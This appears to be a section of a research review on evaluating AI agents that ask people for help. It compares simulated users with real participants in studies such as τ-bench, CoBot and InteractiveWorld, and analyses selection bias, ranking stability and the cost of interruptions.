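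Their model also assumes that asking the same person again produces the same answer, so the robot can't average out a helper's mistakes as it could a noisy sensor's. When the researchers simulated a journey through the building using availability data from a study of 78 offices, the robot's best plan was a longer route past people who were more likely to be in. A robot tested with a stand-in who is always available would have no reason to make that detour.

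In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) studied CoBot, a robot without arms that needs someone to press the lift buttons. They asked 50 people when they would be willing to help. Being in a meeting, having helped recently and having had many requests that week all significantly affected their willingness. CoBot therefore waits by the lift first. If nobody comes, it chooses an office based on the distance, the chance that someone is in and how often it has already asked them.

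People's willingness to help also fell during the project. In the first phase, CoBot completed 66 trips between floors and waited about a minute for help on average, because people were curious and followed it around. By the second phase the novelty had worn off, and it waited an average of 190 seconds by the lift before going to look for someone. A short trial would have made the building's occupants look more helpful than they turned out to be.

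A stand-in with fixed availability leaves out this effect of repeated requests. Suppose the helper in the 100-task example ignores a share of requests equal to half the help rate. The helper then ignores 10% of the sparing version's requests, 25% of the cautious version's and 50% of those from the version that always asks. Their success rates are 76%, 86% and 80%, so the version that always asks loses its lead because its frequent requests lead the helper to ignore more of them.

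Outright refusals may be less common than silence. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), a robot made 216 requests to study participants and got help with most of them. When it got stuck, two people declined to push it because of the effort, and a few others didn't understand what it wanted. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, though, and passers-by might be less patient.

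### Why keep an idealised helper

A perfect helper leaves a lot out, but it makes the results easier to interpret. When the helper always answers correctly and finishes the task, any difference in success between two agents comes from the tasks they did not hand over. With a fallible helper, the difference could also come from one agent being luckier with the answers it got.

Cost is another reason to use a stand-in. Gao and colleagues spent about $10,000 collecting written questions and answers for 29,376 small tasks. They paid for this once, whereas live helpers would have to be paid again for every new agent and every threshold on its curve. Running all of YRC-Bench with people seems impractical, since the expert may have to step in at any moment. Dongre and colleagues say they used a simulator for control and scale, and Gao and colleagues wanted everyone who used their benchmark to get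 the same answers.

If an evaluator tests an agent with a perfect helper and reports its success rate and trial-wise help rate, readers can factor in their own helper's error rate to estimate how the agent would do in their workplace. It is harder to estimate performance with a perfect helper from a test that used an unreliable one, because readers can't tell from the success rate how many failures were the helper's fault.

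The estimate will be poor for agents that keep working after they get an answer, as the *ReSpAct* results show. For these agents, a sensible test would keep the perfect helper for the main comparison and add two shorter runs, one where the helper sometimes answers wrongly and one where it sometimes doesn't reply. The evaluator should decide once per fact whether the helper knows it, so that the agent can't get a better answer by repeating the question.

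Idealised helpers are harder to defend in training. Shim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, only on successful conversations with cooperative users. It then completed 91.6% of booking tasks for cooperative users but 61.2% for users who also asked for services that didn't exist. Adding difficult users to the training raised the 61.2% to 85.7%, and the model did no worse with cooperative users (93.5%).

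## Do results with simulated helpers hold for real people?

When annotators find only 1% or 2% of a simulator's replies wrong, they are judging the replies against the simulator's instructions. A person with the same instructions might have said less, said it later or misread the question. To measure that difference, researchers have to replace the simulator with people and leave the rest of the test unchanged. Two groups did this in 2026, both using a test called τ-bench.

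### People as customers in τ-bench

Yao and colleagues published τ-bench in 2024 to test customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer from a short brief. In one brief, the customer wants to exchange a delivered keyboard and thermostat for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

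The agent can't see the brief, so it has to learn what the customer wants by talking to them. It has a database of orders, tools for changing it and a written policy on what it may do. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent gave the customer any information the brief called for.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared people with language models in the role of the customer, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The 451 people formed three separate groups, each covering all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. On the same tasks, 31 language models also played the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Luck probably raised the highest of the 31 results a little, but it can't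 explain a gap of 14 points across this many conversations.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier mainly by volunteering information. In one task, the agent asked a customer returning an air purifier for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The real person typed only the name and postcode, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same facts in full sentences and immediately wrote that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

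Simulated users also objected less to the agent's mistakes than real people did. When the agent kept opening the wrong airline booking, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while the GPT-4o simulator apologised and told the agent to add bags to that booking.

The true gap may be wider than 14 points, because the researchers kept only the human conversations that GPT-5 judged to be faithful role-play. Among 51 conversations that a researcher also judged, GPT-5 rejected 9 of the 11 the researcher considered bad, but also 6 of the 40 the researcher considered good. If the rejected conversations included the most confused customers, the agent would have succeeded less than 63.6% of the time with unscreened people.

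People's judgments of success also differed from the scoring program's. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Customers can't see the database, so they may miss a wrong change, but the program may also reject a sensible solution its designers hadn't thought of.

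Tests with simulators can also understate how well an agent does with people. Four of the 31 simulators were trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. The researchers attribute this to poor instruction-following, and one of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. They also cite the four models' low scores for resemblance to people, but this explanation is weaker for CoSER-8B, which resembled people more closely than 13 of the 27 general-purpose models did.

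### How closely a simulator resembles people

The resemblance score is the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six parts:

- communication style;
- how much information the customer gives, and how early;
- how the customer expresses doubt and asks questions;
- reactions to errors;
- agreement with people's ratings of the agent;
- agreement with people on how often the agent succeeds.

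The first four parts compare rates of behaviour. If a behaviour occurs at rate M with the simulator and H with people, the score is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite word, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives 48 out of 100.

The researchers call the last part the calibration error. To calculate it, they sort tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the absolute difference between simulated and human success at each level, and average the five differences. The table gives this error in percentage points for six of the simulators, along with the information score and the whole index.

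| Customer | User-Sim Index | Information score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 97.9 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 86.6 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 84.4 | 9.6 |
| CoSER-8B | 67.2 | 71.5 | 10.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.1 | 74.1 | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 71.2 | 8.1 |

Even between two groups of people, the calibration error is 8.1 points, because each group had only 165 conversations. As a simulator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matches that figure, although it has one of the lowest index scores. The agent's overall success rate with a simulator can't differ from its rate with people by more than the calibration error, so its rate with Claude was within about 8 points of its rate with people. A simulator can therefore talk very differently from people and still give a reasonable estimate of how often an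 agent succeeds.

For scoring agents that ask for help, the information score probably matters most, because a customer who volunteers everything leaves the agent little to ask about. The index gives it no more weight than communication style, which includes how often the customer uses dashes. Using a stronger model to simulate the customer doesn't guarantee a higher index. GPT-5 scored 72.4, about the same as GPT-4o-mini at 72.1, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, the lowest of any general-purpose model.

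The researchers also tried a more detailed prompt on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. It became less polite and less forthcoming at the start, as people are, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 points to 29.

### Hard tasks, moderate tasks and the luck of five runs

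Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's score. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, success was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the simulator moved the score by almost nine points. The researchers note that newer models may have seen the tasks in training.

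They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, in eight groups of about 40 and one of 22. Each person did four tasks from a set of 18. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the US participants and 50.0% of the time with GPT-4o playing the customer.

Although that difference is modest, Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators understate success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator and 39.0% with people.

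Part of this pattern comes from how they sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times with the simulator and picked three tasks at each success rate from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. They seem to have taken the simulated success rates from the same five runs, because the published average error for the two levels, 25.9 points, is exactly the average of 30.8 − 0 and 60 − 39.0.

A task that fails five times in a row isn't necessarily impossible. If its true success rate is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Choosing tasks because they failed therefore selects some that were merely unlucky, and these would do better in new runs even with the same simulator. If true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected rate in new runs of

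(k + 1) / 7

| Successes in five simulated runs | Rate used in the comparison | Expected in new simulated runs | Measured with US participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |

On this assumption, sorting explains about 14 of the 31 points on the hardest tasks but only 3 of the 21 on the moderate ones. The agent's 67.8% success rate across all the shop tasks suggests that most are easier than an even spread implies. Allowing for that raises the expected rate to about 19% on the hardest tasks and about 62% on the moderate ones, so sorting explains more of the gap on the hardest tasks and none of it on the moderate ones. The overstatement on moderate tasks is therefore the better supported finding, although it rests on only three tasks.

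When they told the simulator to use polite phrases sparingly and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty level. By the same calculation, if true success rates are evenly spread, about 11 would be expected to move in a second set of five runs with the prompt unchanged. The result therefore gives little support to their interpretation that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt.

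An evaluator can avoid this problem by using one set of runs to sort tasks and another to measure success. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* largely avoids it by sorting tasks by their average success across all its simulators, which depends far less on luck.

### Whose answers the simulator resembles

Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after they controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error against the same simulated results was 11.7 points for the White speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. Sorting can't explain these differences between the groups, because everyone drew from the same 18 tasks.

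Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success was 19 points, though this age range includes the group of 22. Among those aged 18 to 34, success ranged from 41.0% to 49.2% across dialects and countries, and the differences between countries weren't significant. Because the researchers recruited each dialect from one racial group, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

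An average over everyone can therefore hide a large error for the people who will use an agent. A company whose staff resemble the second group would overestimate its agent's success by more than the overall average.

### Agents that did about as well with people

The evidence from household agents is more reassuring. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called REAL, trained to search rooms by camera, move objects and ask about unclear orders such as "Can you help me move a book?" A Gemini model played the user during training. When tested on the same 50 unclear tasks with each type of user, REAL succeeded on 29 with Gemini and 27 with a real person.

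The person's answers averaged 4.3 words and Gemini's 30.2. Most of the extra failures occurred when a short answer didn't distinguish the right object from similar ones nearby. Of 50 Gemini answers that the researchers checked, 47 were accurate and sufficient, two were too vague and one was wrong.

A difference of two successes in 50 is an imprecise estimate of the true gap. Success with the person was 4 points lower, with a 95% interval from 23 points lower to 15 points higher if we treat the two sets of runs as independent. That range includes the 14-point gap from τ-bench. Both users had the same tasks, which probably narrows the interval, but the amount depends on how many tasks had different outcomes, and Mi and colleagues give only the totals.

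Reliably detecting a large gap, such as 78% versus 64%, would take about 160 conversations with each kind of user. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 58% versus 54%, would take about 2,400.

REAL also completed 55% of its unclear tasks on a physical robot, close to its 56.9% in simulation. But it asked only 0.55 questions per task on those, fewer than the 0.90 it asked on tasks that involved opening and closing furniture, so there is no evidence here that it asked most where the orders were least clear.

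An older result, from the 2024 *ReSpAct* experiment, is in the opposite direction to τ-bench's. The household agent did 3.5 points better with a human expert than with an accurate simulated user. That difference could also be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 8 points either way. The two results needn't conflict, because the τ-bench customers were not experts but members of the public working from a brief.

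*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, late October 2026) studies assistants on wearable devices that see what the wearer sees and give advice. A language model plays the wearer and does the physical work in a simulated building. The researchers tested all 16 pairings of four models as assistant and wearer on three kinds of long task. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best assistant with every simulated wearer, and GPT-5.6 was always the worst.

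That is good evidence that the top and bottom of this ranking don't depend on which model plays the wearer. But the researchers told every simulated wearer to follow the assistant's guidance, so the ranking could still be wrong for people who ignore or misunderstand advice.

All four assistants scored highest when Gemini 3.1 Pro played the wearer, but this doesn't show that Gemini is a good proxy for a person, as Wang and colleagues suggest it does. In τ-bench, the simulated customers with whom the agent succeeded most often were further from the human result.

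### Customers who are already waiting

A τ-bench customer starts the conversation, wants something from it and is waiting for a reply. Answering a question takes them a few seconds. An agent that messages an engineer who is busy with other work imposes a different kind of burden. The τ-bench studies provide only indirect evidence about that burden, through what they show about people's answers.

*InteractiveWorld* comes closer, because its assistants choose at each turn whether to speak or stay silent. In one group of tasks, they have to warn the wearer about a mistake, such as leaving home with the fridge open. But a task passes if the objects end up in the right state, so an assistant that warned constantly would not lose marks for the interruptions themselves.

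Both τ-bench studies also tested only one agent with people and didn't vary how readily it asked for help, so they give a single point for each kind of customer instead of a curve of success against help. Help rates, like success rates, can differ between simulated customers and people. In the *Lost in Simulation* conversations, the agent asked questions in 51.8% of its turns with simulated customers and 56.3% with people. An agent may need more help from a person to do the same work.

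Results from simulators can therefore mislead us about how much an answer helps, how much answering burdens the person, and which agent is better. Each of these questions needs a separate experiment.

### How much an answer helps

A simulator can overstate an agent's success rate and still understate the benefit of asking, which is the gain over unaided success. In a hypothetical example, an agent working only from real people's opening messages succeeds 40% of the time, and asking questions raises this to 64%. If a simulator puts more detail into its opening message, the two figures might rise to 60% and 78%. The measured benefit of asking would then be 18 points instead of 24.

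A simulator that never forgets or misunderstands has the opposite effect, because its accuracy matters only when the agent asks. Failed conversations suggest that this effect is real too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of the human errors probably came from the role-play, since participants can forget details they were assigned, such as which keyboard to ask for. Real customers may make fewer errors of that kind.

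These two biases have opposite effects, so we can't tell from the success rates whether simulators make asking look more or less valuable than it is.

Researchers could test this by comparing the same agent with and without the ability to ask, both with people and with a simulator. The participants should want the result themselves, perhaps because they are spending a small budget on something they will keep, and should record what they want beforehand so that the researchers can check the outcome. Simulated runs can be repeated until their noise hardly matters. At success rates like those in the example, about 370 human conversations with questions and 370 without would then be enough to reliably detect a 10-point error in the simulator's estimate of the benefit of asking. The conversations without questions are quick because the person only writes the opening request.

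A second design would isolate the effect of the answers. When the agent asks its first question, researchers would save the state of the run, put the question to both a person and a simulator, and continue from that state with each answer. Because the runs are identical up to that point, any consistent difference in success must come from the answers and what follows them.

### How much it costs

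Simulators provide almost no evidence about how burdensome people find it to answer an agent's questions. After each τ-bench conversation, people said whether the agent had asked too few or too many questions and how much effort the answers took. Language models can fill in the same survey, but they tend to rate the agent higher than people do. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and by 18% for overall performance. A simulated user's report of little annoyance is poor evidence that people would feel the same.

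Simulated users also comply with requests that people might refuse. The assistants in *InteractiveWorld* asked the wearer to walk around a room for a better view or turn packages over to show their labels. When Claude Fable 5.1 completed tasks for blind users, it had the simulated wearer carry out 6.75 times as many actions as necessary.

Measuring this burden requires people with their own work, such as proofreading, whose speed and accuracy researchers can track. An agent would interrupt them at random times with a randomly assigned number of questions, and some people would get none. The researchers would record how long people took to answer, how long they took to return to their earlier pace, and any extra mistakes they made. They could then convert the lost time into a penalty for asking for help.

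The study should include both useful and needless questions, with interruptions of equal length, to test whether people mind the needless ones more. It should also run for several weeks, since the people who helped the office robot CoBot became less willing once the novelty wore off. In a one-hour session, participants might not have time to tire of the agent.

### Whether the same agent wins

A simulator bias that affects every agent equally, such as adding 14 points to each score, doesn't change their ranking. Two agents swap places only if the simulator favours the weaker one by more than the true gap between them.

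Agents that ask different amounts are the most likely to swap ranks when real people replace simulated helpers. An agent that rarely asks gains most from a customer who volunteers everything, while one that often asks gains most from a customer who always answers correctly. In the 100-task example, the sparing and cautious versions tie at a penalty of 0.57 per request. If people volunteered less, so that the sparing version's success fell from 78% to 68% and the cautious version's from 95% to 91%, they would tie at 0.77. If people instead gave wrong answers to a fifth of requests, they would tie at 0.37. At a penalty of 0.5, the cautious version wins in the first case and the sparing version in the second.

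The 451-person study repeated part of its work with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the five simulators it tried ranked in largely the same order. But this ranks only the simulators, and no people talked to the second agent. *SimulatorArena*, a 2025 comparison of 18 assistants on mathematics and writing, is more relevant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports that simulators in that comparison agreed better with human evaluations when given a profile of the user, but cautions that results from chat may not carry over to agents that use tools.

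The 451-person study recommends using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard cases. Evaluators should then report whether the ranking stayed the same. For agents that ask for help, the tests with people should include at least two thresholds per agent, so that readers can compare tie prices as well as success rates. Evaluators should choose the easy and hard tasks using runs other than those they report, or the sorting problem will return.

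Even a large human study won't reliably distinguish every pair of agents. Separating success rates of 65% and 70% takes nearly 1,400 conversations per agent, almost three times the total in the 451-person study. With a limited budget, it makes sense to use human conversations to compare agents that score similarly with simulators but ask for help at very different rates, because the simulator is most likely to have ranked those pairs wrongly.
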